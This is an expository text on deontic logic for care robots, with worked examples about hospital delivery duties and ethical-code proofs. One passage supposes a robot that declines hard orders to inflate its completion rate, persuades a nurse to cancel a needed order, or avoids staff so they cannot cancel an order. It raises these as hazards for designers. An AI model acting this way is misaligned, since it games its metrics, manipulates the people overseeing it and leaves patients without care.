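4. The robot performs an action only if there is a proof that it is permissible.

The robot must also perform every relevant action that is obligatory, "subject to ties and conflicts". Without this second requirement, a robot that never left its dock might pass, because it would do nothing impermissible.

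Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail the next day. Bringsjord (2006) wrote in the slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, "Enumerative induction will get us killed." But a proof about a robot depends on facts that people supply, such as the floor plan, and people check those facts by observation and testing.

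The 2006 paper gives another reason for formal logic, which is that a robot can't take instructions such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in English. That has changed, as the plain-English robot constitutions of Sermanet and colleagues show. Asimov's laws are also harder to formalise than they look. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch the first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction:

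∀x∀y∀p((x is a robot & y is a human) → (p injures y → O[x: ¬p]))

Under this formula, every robot ought to see to it that no human suffers any injury. No robot could comply, because "sees to it" requires the robot to guarantee the outcome.

Some logics are undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a formula follows from given premises. A robot that waits for a proof in such a logic may wait forever. Bringsjord and colleagues used John Horty's logic of what agents ought to do, which Yuko Murakami had axiomatised and proved decidable. But their general method translates each deontic logic into first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", which is undecidable.

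They propose that if the program reaches no verdict, the robot suspends the action and people work out what it should do. This is sensible for an action like switching off a machine, but suspending the action may also breach a duty when the action is giving a patient a painkiller.

### Two robots in intensive care

The paper's example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, fourteen years after the paper was published. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who should recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them. R2 could delay the painkiller to save the hospital money.

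Let t mean "the life support is terminated" and d mean "the painkiller is delayed". Bringsjord and colleagues call the four candidate codes J, J\*, O and O\*, but O already means obligation, so the last two are B and B\* here.

| Code | Obligations |
|---|---|
| J | O[R1: t] |
| J\* | O[R1: t] and O[R2: d] |
| B | O[R2: ¬d] |
| B\* | O[R2: ¬d] and O[R1: ¬t] |

J is a harsh utilitarian code and J\* extends it to the second robot. B is closer to common sense, and B\* extends it to the first robot. The four possible outcomes have a ranking too:

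| | R2 gives the painkiller on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps the life support on | best | bad |
| R1 switches it off | very bad | worst |

For each code, the program asks whether the best outcome follows. With B\*, it does:

1. Suppose B\* is in force. Then O[R1: ¬t] and O[R2: ¬d].
2. The robots do what they are obligated to do, so [R1: ¬t] and [R2: ¬d].
3. According to the table of outcomes, this is the best one.

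None of the other codes guarantees the best outcome. J requires R1 to switch off the life support, so the outcome is very bad or worst, depending on R2. J\* guarantees the worst outcome. B requires R2 to give the painkiller on time but leaves R1 free to switch off the life support, so the outcome could be the best or very bad. A program called a model finder can show that B doesn't guarantee the best outcome by finding one case that satisfies B in which R1 switches off the life support.

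Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under B\*. This is a little too strong, because B\* guarantees that outcome, but it can also happen under B if R1 leaves the life support on.

Anyone can check the proof with an ordinary theorem prover for first-order logic. Such a prover has no sign for obligation, so the operators become functions that build names for formulas. The term o(r1, n(t)) names the formula "R1 ought to see to it that the life support is not terminated". Writing T in front of the term asserts that the named formula is a theorem, so part of B\* becomes:

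B\* → T(o(r1, n(t)))

A nested obligation has one o inside another. None of the four codes contains a nested obligation, but step 2 of the proof depends on one.

### The assumption about "stringent" obligations

Step 2 needs a special assumption, because "the robot ought to do it" does not imply "the robot does it". Bringsjord and colleagues assume that robots meet all "stringent obligations", which they write as follows, for either robot r:

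O[r: O[r: p]] → [r: p]

If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. An obligation is "stringent" when the agent ought to see to it that it has that obligation. At least in the formula, the word does not refer to strictness or weight.

According to a note in the paper, an obligation to be on time for a meeting is more "severe or demanding" if you are also obligated to see to it that you have that obligation. This is doubtful. Suppose one doctor ought to sign up for a night shift and does so, while another signs up as a favour. Both now have a duty to turn up. The first doctor's duty is stringent in the paper's sense, but it doesn't seem any weightier than the second doctor's.

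The codes also contain only single obligations, such as O[R1: ¬t], while the assumption applies to double ones, so the proof also needs the premise that the obligations in the codes are stringent. Bringsjord and colleagues say that proving this is a task for a human working with an interactive prover. They liken the formula to a known theorem of modal logic, ◇□p → □p, meaning that if p is possibly necessary, it is necessary.

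The paper's formula only partly resembles the theorem, because it ends in an action, while the theorem's closest counterpart ends in an obligation. The theorem has □ on both sides of the arrow, so that counterpart is O[r: O[r: p]] → O[r: p], which is OOp → Op with an agent added.

Whether any obligations are stringent depends on which version of stit one uses. Horty's logic uses a version named after Brian Chellas, which requires an agent's choice to guarantee the result but does not require that the result could have failed. An agent therefore sees to anything inevitable. In this logic, a robot's obligations at a given moment are the same whichever choice it makes, so if O[R1: ¬t] is true, every choice open to R1 guarantees that it is true. Whatever every choice guarantees also counts as something the agent ought to see to. So every obligation is stringent, and the assumption amounts to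 this:

O[r: p] → [r: p]

In other words, the robots do everything they ought to do. Deliberative stit gives the opposite result, because in it nobody can see to something inevitable. With Belnap and Bartha's definition of obligation, a robot could then have a stringent obligation only if every possible future contained a violation. If some future has no violations, the assumption never applies and the proof stops at step 1.

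The version that works can't describe a robot that fails without contradiction. Suppose B\* is in force but R2's dispenser jams and the painkiller is late. The premises still imply that the painkiller is on time. From this contradiction the prover can derive anything, including that R1 ought to switch off the life support.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that people will break their obligations even if robots never do, and that their method doesn't cover what a robot should do then. They restate Chisholm's four sentences using a surgeon who ought to operate but doesn't, and say they are working on logics that can handle such cases.

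The stringency assumption also differs from the upholding principle for a robot, O[r: (O[r: p] → [r: p])], which is a duty to uphold duties that the robot can break. The assumption is a prediction that the robot won't break its obligations, and only the robot's engineers can make that prediction true. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argued that ethical control would be "dangerously brittle" unless engineers built it into the operating system. Their proposal addresses how a robot comes to obey its code, whereas the hospital proof assumes that it does.

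The codes also do not require either robot to stay able to do its duty. Under B\*, R2 must give the painkiller on time but has no duty to check the dispenser at the start of its shift. The assumption that a robot always does what it ought to do makes such a duty seem superfluous, because the robot must then always have been able to do it.

### Who chooses the code

If the overseers chose J\*, the same method would prove that R1 ought to switch off the life support. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the code. They express no preference among ethical theories and say they aim to provide technology that supports other people's preferences.

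They also suggest that the queries can help to choose the code, since only B\* guarantees the best outcome. But somebody has already decided which outcome is best, and the ranking leaves out the five people waiting for organs. Someone who cared most about the organs and the hospital's budget would put the "worst" outcome first, and the same four queries would then select J\*. People can use the program to find which code leads to the outcome they prefer, which is useful when a code is long, but they have to decide for themselves which outcome that is.

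Bringsjord and colleagues recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

### Lokhorst's meta-ethical robot

In 2011 Lokhorst asked whether a robot could assess the reasoning it applies to its duties. A list of duties may be consistent under one logic and inconsistent under another, so a robot with a fixed list might still need to choose a logic. Lokhorst sketched a "meta-ethical robot" with nine modules and tested the idea with freely available software. Seven modules each contain a logic with no symbol for obligation, and the eighth contains Mally's 1926 axioms. The ninth, called Meta, combines these axioms with each of the seven logics in turn and accepts or rejects the result.

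Meta checks four formulas. Three of them are undesirable:

- A → OA. Whatever is the case is obligatory.
- OA → A. Whatever is obligatory is the case.
- O(A or B) → (OA or OB). If the robot ought to take the lift or the ramp, then either it ought to take the lift or it ought to take the ramp. This removes the robot's freedom to choose between them.

The desirable formula is OA → ¬O¬A, which is axiom D. The first two formulas together are the collapse that Menger found in Mally's system, so Meta describes a search for a logic in which Mally's axioms no longer lead to that collapse.

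For each formula, a theorem prover searches for a proof while another program searches for a counterexample, and the search ends when one of them succeeds. The table shows which formulas Mally's axioms imply in each logic:

| Base logic | A → OA | OA → A | O(A or B) → (OA or OB) | OA → ¬O¬A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz's logic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
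| Intuitionistic logic | yes | no | no | yes |
| R | no | no | no | no |
| RM | no | no | yes | no |
| RM3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| KR | no | no | no | yes |
| *Wanted* | *no* | *no* | *no* | *yes* |

Only KR passes. Lokhorst's article has a published erratum, which anyone who wants to reuse the table should consult.

In the first logic, "if A then B" means that B follows necessarily from A. Lokhorst used a very weak system of this kind, and the collapse still occurred. Łukasiewicz's logic allows infinitely many degrees between true and false. In this logic, the prover took several hours to find the two halves of the collapse, and each derivation was about a hundred lines long. The last four are relevance logics, like the one in which Lokhorst and Goble avoided the collapse. R is the basic system, and the other three add axioms to it.

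Intuitionistic logic passes three of the four tests, but it does worse than the table suggests. The second half of Menger's proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that OA is true and A is false. This step is also valid in intuitionistic logic, so Mally's axioms imply OA → ¬¬A, which means that nothing obligatory is false. Intuitionistic logic only blocks the last step, from ¬¬A to A. Meta would not have detected this, because it checks for OA → A and not for the slightly weaker OA → ¬¬A. It rejects the logic anyway because of A → OA.

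KR has its own weakness because it adds the axiom (A & ¬A) → B to R, which makes a contradiction imply everything. Suppose the home-care robot uses KR, and its smoke rule and consent rule give Oc and O¬c, where c is "the robot calls". Mally's Axiom II combines these into O(c & ¬c), and Axiom I then gives Oq for any q, so the robot ought to flood the kitchen after all. The derivation fails in R, which lacks the added axiom.

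Meta rejects R only because R doesn't yield axiom D. The lack of D could be an advantage for a robot whose duties might conflict.

Lokhorst also mentions a criterion that Meta doesn't use, avoiding "is-ought fallacies". These are theorems that derive an obligation, or the absence of one, from premises that don't mention obligation. KR has such theorems, for example (A & ¬A) → OB. R plus Mally's axioms is the only one of the seven systems without them, although Lokhorst doubted that the computer could discover this by itself. If Meta had also used this criterion, it would have rejected all seven logics.

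So the result depends on the criteria, as the hospital result depended on the ranking of outcomes. Lokhorst built in Mally's axioms and the four criteria, which he took from Mally and his commentators. The robot can switch only the base logic, so it can never conclude, as most later logicians did, that the axioms are at fault. Richter (2026) argues in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that machine ethics still lacks a theoretical grounding in metaethics, and that the same is true of chatbots that people consult for moral orientation.

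R and KR are both undecidable, so Meta could have run forever without producing a result for either. Lokhorst remarks that this would be fatal for a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield. In this experiment the programs settled all four formulas, but after accepting KR, the robot would have to reason about its duties in an undecidable logic. Four successful tests don't guarantee that it could determine, for example, whether it ought to call an ambulance.

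Meta would also reject the assumption behind the hospital proof. If every obligation is stringent, that assumption amounts to OA → A for robots, which is on Meta's list of undesirable formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted robots that always do what they ought, while Lokhorst wanted a logic in which obligations can go unmet. An engineer can have both by leaving OA → A out of the logic and trying to build a robot that satisfies it.

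### Evaluating obligations without being bound by them

The meta-ethical robot reasons about systems of obligation, but it has no obligation to uphold any of them. Meta outputs "accept" or "reject". The robot could accept KR, derive from it that the medicine ought to arrive by noon, and then do nothing. All nine modules would still have worked correctly, because none of them connects a derived obligation to an action.

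This is so even though the logic it accepts contains the upholding principle, O(OA → A), which follows from Mally's Axiom III in all seven base logics. The robot can print that formula without leaving its dock. Meta doesn't check for the principle, and adding it to the criteria wouldn't change the results, because all seven logics would pass.

The hospital example assumes a link from formulas to behaviour that the logic itself does not provide. A designer could provide this link by programming the robot to do whatever Meta's chosen logic makes obligatory. The robot would then act on its obligations because of that programming, not because the logic contains O(OA → A).

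### A moral Turing test

A robot's conduct is easier to examine than its logic. In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a computer passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm discuss a moral version, in which a robot passes if its actions meet at least the ethical standards that people normally accept. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm favour a comparative test that Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000, because robots that only had to be indistinguishable from people could be as fallible as people. That test compares how consistently moral the agents are across a range of situations.

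To pass, a robot doesn't need free will. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm follow Drew McDermott in distinguishing ethical reasoning from ethical decision-making, which involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest. An ethical decision-maker must be free to do the selfish thing. A robot can reason ethically without that freedom, but it needs a representation of what acting freely means, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm use Prior's branching time for this. The robot's logic then distinguishes three statements about tomorrow:

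- p *may* happen: p is true in at least one possible future.
- p *will* happen: p is true in the future that actually comes about.
- p *must* happen: p is true in every possible future.

Prior preferred the stricter "Peircean" theory, in which "p will happen" is true only if p happens in every possible future. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm choose the "Ockhamistic" theory, which distinguishes "will" from "must", because it is closer to everyday reasoning.

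The choice between the Peircean and Ockhamistic theories affects what the robot is obliged to do. Suppose the robot predicts at nine that the medicine will be late. On the Peircean theory, the prediction is true only if punctual delivery is already impossible. If it is true, the robot no longer has a duty to be on time, by the Kantian principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. On the Ockhamistic theory, the prediction can be true while punctual delivery is still possible, in which case the robot still has the duty and should hurry.

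Prior held in 1949 that our true present obligation "could be automatically inferred" from complete descriptions of the situation and the relevant moral rules, if we could ever have both. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think we can't, which is another reason they confine such systems to limited domains. They add that a system that passes may still make unsatisfactory decisions in practice, because modelling moral reasoning is different from deciding what to do.

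Behaviour alone can't establish why a robot acts well. Aristotle distinguished being good from acting well, and Kant held that the reason for an action matters. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also use James Moor's classification of ethical machines. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that blocks suspicious withdrawals, has safeguards built into its design. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics, and a full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentions and free will. In a restricted domain, an implicit agent could pass the same test as an explicit one.

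Suppose one robot contains the upholding principle and a program that acts on it, and another has only a delivery timetable. If every duty in the test is on the timetable, the two behave identically. A tester can learn more by giving both robots a new duty, such as fetching a blood sample at one o'clock, which the robot with only a timetable will ignore. But a third robot could have a procedure for adding new orders to its timetable, and it would fetch the sample without any principle about obligations. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept for engineering purposes that behavior can't show whether a robot contains the principle, since we can judge other people only by their performance too.

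They are less willing to accept it as an account of ethics. They cite the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who held that the basic ethical demand is to act entirely for the sake of the other person. Someone who helps because help is demanded has already fallen short: "What is demanded is that the demand should not have been necessary." By that standard, a robot that brings the medicine because it ought to fulfil its obligations helps the patient for the wrong reason, and a further obligation to fulfil its obligations would not give it a better one.

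## Whether having an obligation means having to ensure it is met

An obligation to fulfil one's obligations could change what people do beforehand, even if it does not improve their motives. For example, someone who has to walk the dog this afternoon and is likely to forget should probably set an alarm. In *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, Immerman (2018) asks whether an obligation generally brings further obligations of this kind.

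The English is awkward. "Anita ought to walk the dog" makes sense, but "Anita ought to ought to walk the dog" hardly does. Immerman finds several clearer ideas behind the awkward sentence and turns two of them into principles:

- The acquiring principle (OOAcquire): if one ought to do something, and one has to decide whether to acquire an obligation to do it, one ought to acquire that obligation.
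- The ensuring principle (OOEnsure): if one has an obligation to do something, one ought to ensure that the obligation is fulfilled.

"Ought" here takes account of all the relevant facts, including those the agent doesn't know, and no other moral ought overrides it.

The acquiring principle needs its middle clause. Suppose the dog needs walking, Anita is the only one at home, and nobody has asked her. She ought to walk the dog, but she doesn't have to look for someone to promise it to. If Roger asks her to walk the dog, she has to decide whether to agree, and then the principle applies.

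But if Anita already ought to walk the dog, it is odd that she can acquire an obligation to do so by promising. Immerman tentatively answers that obligations with different grounds can count as different obligations. Anita would then have one obligation from her responsibility for the dog and another from her promise. Mark Brown would count these as one obligation, since the same walk fulfils both.

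### Two arguments borrowed from the theory of knowledge

Immerman models both principles on the "KK principle", which holds that if you know something, you are in a position to know that you know it. Philosophers dispute the arguments for KK. Immerman doesn't try to settle the dispute, and claims only that if those arguments are plausible, parallel arguments about obligation are too.

The argument for the ensuring principle starts from internalism, the view that whether a belief is justified depends only on internal matters, such as the believer's experiences. We have special access to these, so nothing seems to stop somebody who knows something from finding out that they know it. The parallel argument has three steps:

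1. Strictly speaking, we are obligated only to do internal things, such as forming an intention.
2. We have special control over internal things.
3. So nothing stops us from ensuring that we fulfil our obligations, and we ought to ensure it.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. Immerman supports it with pairs of drivers who meet an animal on the road. In the first pair, one driver swerves to avoid the animal. The other tries to hit it, but the car is faulty and swerves anyway. The animal survives both times, yet arguably only the first driver did what they ought to do. In the second pair, both drivers try to swerve, but one car fails to respond. Arguably, both drivers did what they ought to do.

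Even if the premise is right about drivers, it fits a hospital robot badly, because the ward needs the medicine, not just an attempt to bring it. The last step also needs more support, since Anita being free to ensure something doesn't show that she ought to. One could defend this step by saying that forming an intention and ensuring that one forms it are the same act, but then the ensuring principle adds nothing to the original duty.

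The argument also doesn't seem to cover the alarm, the example that makes the principle attractive. Anita needs an alarm because she controls what she intends now but doesn't directly control what she will remember to do at four o'clock.

The argument for the acquiring principle starts from an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans. If somebody asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the world, not by inspecting your own mind. Intentions seem to work the same way. If somebody asks whether you intend to walk the dog, you weigh the reasons for and against walking it. In an example from Gregory Kavka, somebody offers you a million dollars merely for intending to eat something mildly toxic tomorrow. You can't form the intention directly in response to the money, because the money isn't a reason to eat the toxic thing.

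Immerman adds that you can properly take on an obligation only if you intend to fulfil it. Deciding whether to take it on therefore amounts to deciding whether to do what it requires. If you ought to do what it requires, you ought to take on the obligation.

That added premise is the questionable one. Immerman says that a promise made with no intention of keeping it doesn't seem like a real promise. But somebody who borrows money and never means to repay it still owes the money. The premise is even harder to apply to a robot that receives its orders from scheduling software, which may not require the robot to intend anything first.

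### Professor Procrastinate

Immerman applies both principles to a well-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces to Holly Smith in 1978. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's version, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the next best is that he declines. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, which is what would happen if he accepted. He would be able to write it, but he would keep putting it off.

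Three principles seem to apply:

- The fact that you won't fulfil an obligation isn't enough, by itself, to keep you from having it.
- If you ought to do something, you ought to take the necessary means to doing it.
- If doing one thing will lead to worse consequences than doing another, you ought not to do it.

The professor ought to write the review, because his future laziness doesn't excuse him under the first principle. He can't write it without accepting the invitation, so under the second principle he ought to accept. But accepting will lead to worse consequences than declining, so under the third he ought not to accept.

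Immerman combines the ensuring principle with a version of "ought implies can", on which whatever you ought to do at a given time, you can do at that time. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the professor ought to write the review.
2. By the ensuring principle, he ought to ensure that he writes it.
3. By "ought implies can", there is something he can do now that ensures it.
4. So if there is nothing he can do now that ensures it, he has no obligation to write the review.

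The story leaves open whether he has a way to bind himself to write. He could, for example, promise to give a large sum to a charity he loathes if he fails to write. If that would work, he can have the obligation after all, and he ought to accept the invitation and make the promise. The acquiring principle implies much the same, that he ought to accept only if he can fully commit himself to writing.

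The first two principles still hold. When the professor has no obligation, it is because he can't now make sure that he will write, not because he won't. Immerman revises the third. Suppose you could easily ask politely for the peas at dinner, but if you asked, you would ask rudely, which is worse than reaching across the table. You ought to ask politely, not reach. So the principle should compare the *best way* of doing one thing with the best way of doing the other.

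### What the professor would do and what he could do

Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than accepting would. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, argue that the two sides disagree about whether facts about what people would freely do can even partly determine their obligations, as actualists believe. Both sides usually write as if there were a definite fact about what the professor would do, whereas *Probabilism* proposes a solution that allows for an open future.

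A drawback of possibilism is that following its advice can lead to disaster. If the professor accepts, as possibilism requires, he won't write, and that is the worst outcome. The example can be changed so that somebody dies as a result. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and also a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. Chisholm's four sentences about the man and his neighbours have the same structure.

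Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that the professor ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept. This is inconsistent in SDL because accepting and writing entails accepting, so O(a & w) implies Oa, which conflicts with O¬a. Jackson and Pargetter therefore reject the principle that an obligation to do two things together implies an obligation to do each.

Critics usually object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's most extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could avoid killing anyone.

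### Whether unreliable agents get off too lightly

The ensuring principle, combined with "ought implies can", also releases some people from obligations because of their character, though fewer than actualism does. Suppose the professor would accept only in order to deceive, but would write the review if he decided now to accept and write it. Under simple actualism, he should still decline. The ensuring principle does not excuse him, because he can make a decision now that would ensure the review gets written.

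The ensuring principle is stricter than possibilism in one case. In an example by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy ought to give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead, because he *could* play tonight and still give tomorrow. The ensuring principle requires him to make sure that he gives, so he ought to read. Like the hospital robot's hour of charging, Andy's reading prepares him to meet a later obligation.

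The difficult case is the professor who can do nothing now that would get him to write. Immerman's verdict is that he has no obligation to write, which means his own bad habits release him. Critics have made the same objection to securitism, the view that obligations depend on what an agent can now secure. Immerman's answer was that the professor's inability releases him, not his failure to write. But he seems to be unable only in the sense that he will freely fail to write whatever he does now, so the answer does little to meet the objection.

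Thomason's distinction between deciding what to do now and passing judgement later helps with part of the problem. At half past eleven, the robot's battery is flat and it can no longer ensure the delivery, so it has no duty to deliver. But at nine it could still have charged, so it had the duty then and broke it. A robot that left the factory with a bad battery could never ensure the delivery, so it never had the duty, and any fault would lie with whoever put it on the ward.

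The word "ensure" raises a further difficulty. If it means "guarantee", hardly anybody can ensure anything, since Anita may sleep through the alarm and the lift may jam. Together with "ought implies can", the ensuring principle would then eliminate nearly every duty. If it means "make likely enough", whether a robot has a duty depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a robot that can make delivery 96% likely has a duty to deliver, and one that can make it only 90% likely has none, even if the ward has no other robot.

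A weaker principle avoids this: if you have an obligation, you ought to take the reasonable steps available to you that make it more likely to be met. It releases nobody from their obligations, and Anita still ought to set the alarm. It doesn't solve the professor's puzzle, because it gives no reason to deny that he ought to write the review, but that limitation seems acceptable for a robot.

### What "can" means

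So far "can" has meant "can now ensure". *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) collects ten readings of "ought implies can" from philosophers and logicians. Three of them lead to different conclusions about the robot with the flat battery. It is half past eleven, the robot can't move, and a nurse could still bring the medicine by noon. As before, m means that the medicine arrives by noon, and [r: m] means that the robot's choice guarantees it. ◇ means that something is still possible now, and O stands for the robot's obligations.

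| Ought implies … | Formula | At half past eleven |
|---|---|---|
| actually possible | Om → ◇m | The duty can stand, because the nurse could bring the medicine. |
| ability | Om → ◇[r: m] | The duty has lapsed, because no choice open to the robot guarantees delivery. |
| normatively able | Om → O◇[r: m] | The duty can stand, and the robot ought to be able to fulfil it. |

The other seven don't separate these verdicts so clearly. The weakest rules out only contradictory duties. Several require that the agent or the world could bring about a violation, which excludes a duty to make "the medicine arrives or it doesn't" true. The most demanding requires the agent to be able to guarantee either that the duty is fulfilled or that it is violated.

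The "normatively able" principle is the modest version of the hospital robot's standing duty, Op → OCp, where "can" means "has a choice that guarantees". Van Berkel and Lyon attribute the nested version, O(Op → Cp), to Hintikka, though his "can" doesn't refer to an agent. They show that a version with an agent is a theorem of some of their systems.

The professor's case depends on a similar distinction. Smith described two senses in which the professor can write the review. In the first, he can accept, and once he has accepted he will be able to write it. In the second, if he wanted *now* to write the review next month, he would write it, which may not be true of him. Possibilists count the first kind of ability as enough for an obligation. Immerman's argument requires something closer to the second.

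The ensuring principle has a close formal counterpart in these logics, Op → O[r: p]. If something ought to be the case for the robot, the robot ought to see to it. Adding this formula changes what the weaker readings of "can" imply:

1. Suppose Om.
2. By the ensuring formula, O[r: m].
3. By "ought implies actually possible", applied to [r: m], it follows that ◇[r: m].

Anyone who accepts the ensuring formula and the weak reading is committed to "ought implies ability". *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) makes the same point about a related family of logics. Immerman therefore doesn't need a demanding sense of "can" to release the professor, because the demand comes from "ensure".

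One can also accept the ensuring formula and reject both of those readings. "Ought implies normatively able" still follows, because the robot is able to guarantee whatever it does guarantee. The flat battery is then no excuse, and the robot ought to deliver the medicine, ought to ensure that it does, and ought to be able to. This requires the ideal alternatives to include situations that the robot can no longer reach, such as one in which it charged at nine. Van Berkel and Lyon's basic system allows that.

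When a robot can no longer meet a duty, an engineer can treat the duty as lapsed when choosing the robot's next act and as still standing when reviewing what the robot did earlier. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that people are obligated to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do at the time. Van Berkel discusses Vranas's example of an essay due within a certain period and asks whether the obligation disappears if the writer waits until it is too late. His logics of "ought implies can" do not represent time, and he leaves the question open.

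### Upholding a duty and ensuring it

The upholding principle, O(Op → p), and the ensuring principle require different things, though they sound alike. Immerman doesn't discuss O(Op → p), and the comparison in the rest of this section, including its application to the robot, is this reference's own.

A person can comply with the upholding principle by doing their duty or by seeing to it that the duty no longer exists, as with a cancelled order. The ensuring principle applies only to someone who has a duty, and it requires that the duty be fulfilled.

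They also differ over luck. Suppose the robot can take the ramp, which is certain to get it there by noon, or the lift, which may jam:

```
ramp ---> a   medicine on time
lift ---> b   medicine on time
     ---> c   lift jams, medicine late
```

Let a and b be the ideal outcomes, whichever outcome comes about. The medicine is on time in both, so Om is true. No duty to bring it on time is broken in either, so the upholding principle holds. But in b the robot took the lift, which didn't guarantee that the medicine would be on time. So it is not true that the robot ought to see to the delivery, and the ensuring formula fails. To satisfy it, the hospital would have to stop counting b, where the medicine was on time by luck, as ideal.

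More generally, Van Berkel and Lyon prove that Op → O[r: p] doesn't follow in one of their systems that includes "ought implies ability". In that system, the ideal outcomes are always among those open at the present moment, and all outcomes open at that moment share the same ideals. Every ideal outcome is therefore ideal by its own standard, which is the condition for the upholding principle. So a robot can be subject to the upholding principle, and be able to ensure that its duties are met, without having to ensure it.

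The ensuring formula doesn't imply the upholding principle either. A counterexample is the three-world model in which w0 leads to w1 and w1 leads to w2, with only one choice for the robot at each world. In van Berkel and Lyon's version of stit, that choice guarantees whatever is true there, so the ensuring formula holds everywhere. But the upholding principle fails at w0, because a duty exists at w1 and is broken there.

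### Four things the robot might do

The ward orders the medicine at nine, for delivery by noon. The table compares four things the robot could do in the meantime.

| The robot … | Upholding principle | Ensuring principle |
|---|---|---|
| charges its battery | Complies only if the medicine then arrives. | Takes a required step, if the charge was doubtful. |
| sets a reminder | Complies only if the medicine then arrives. | Takes a required step, if it might forget. |
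| declines a second order it would fail to carry out | Complies, since it has no second duty to break. | Doesn't apply to the second order. |
| gets the first order withdrawn | Complies, since the duty no longer exists. | Doesn't comply. The duty ends without being fulfilled. |

Even without the ensuring principle, the robot may be required to charge, since axiom K can make sufficient charge obligatory as a condition of delivery. A reminder isn't necessary for delivery, because the robot might remember without one. The duty to deliver therefore doesn't require a reminder by itself, although the ensuring principle does.

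Declining the second order is harmless if the robot couldn't have completed it. If the robot could have completed it by charging first, the acquiring principle may require it to accept the order and charge. A designer who measures only the share of accepted orders that the robot completes will miss this, because the robot could reach 100% by declining every difficult order.

The fourth act should worry a designer most, because a robot that aims to make Om → m true can succeed by persuading the nurse that the patient doesn't need the medicine. Its log would contain no violated obligation, even though the patient would not get the medicine.

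A robot that aims only to fulfil its obligations has a reason to prevent their cancellation. Suppose it has to ensure that medicine arrives by noon, but the patient goes home at eleven and the nurse wants to cancel the order. The robot then has a reason to avoid the nurse, because it can't fulfil a cancelled order. The duty should therefore read "deliver by noon unless the ward withdraws the order", with a separate rule against seeking a withdrawal to avoid the work. The robot must still be free to report at ten that its battery is failing. The ward can then send a nurse with the medicine, which fulfils the duty that it arrive by noon.

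Meeting duties in this stronger way matters because other people plan around what the robot is supposed to do. If nothing goes wrong, the robot that risks the lift and the one that checks its battery and takes the ramp both make their deliveries. But a nurse who can't tell whether something will go wrong has to keep checking, or keep a second dose ready. A robot that starts work at nine on ensuring a noon delivery can also find out then that it can't, while the ward still has three hours to find somebody else.

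Some designers have given robots a duty of this general kind. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson) lists "maximize readiness" among a care robot's duties, along with honouring commitments and minimising harm. The robot ranks its possible actions using a principle learned from cases and performs the top-ranked one. In an example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), when charging scores +1 for readiness and −1 for commitments, and reminding the patient scores the reverse, the robot reminds the patient.

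That scheme treats readiness as competing with the robot's commitments, which it sometimes does, since a robot can't remind anyone while it is on its charger. But a robot needs to be ready largely so that it can meet later commitments, and a fixed score for readiness doesn't depend on what those are. Under the ensuring principle, an hour of charging would matter more before an insulin delivery than before an empty afternoon.

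## Programs that plan under or are checked against obligations, 2020 to 2026

The care robot's designers scored each of its duties. Another approach is to score whole courses of events and work out the duties from those scores. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) applied this approach to self-driving cars, using a logic by John Horty called dominance act utilitarianism. In 2021 they turned the approach into a working program.

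### Duties derived from values

As in other stit logics, time branches and each choice leaves a group of histories open, but here every history also has a value. One choice dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, its worst outcome is at least as good as the other choice's best, and sometimes better. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. O[r: p] means that every optimal choice open to the robot guarantees p.

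Suppose, with invented values, that the hospital robot can take the ramp or the lift:

```
ramp ---> 5   medicine on time, but slowly
     ---> 6   medicine on time
lift ---> 8   medicine early
     ---> 0   lift jams, medicine late
```

The lift could lead to a better outcome than the ramp's best or a worse one than the ramp's worst. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal. Because the lift doesn't guarantee punctual delivery, the robot has no obligation to see to it that the medicine is on time. If an early arrival were worth 4 instead of 8, the ramp would dominate and the robot would have that obligation. Whoever assigns the values therefore also determines the robot's obligations, perhaps without meaning to.

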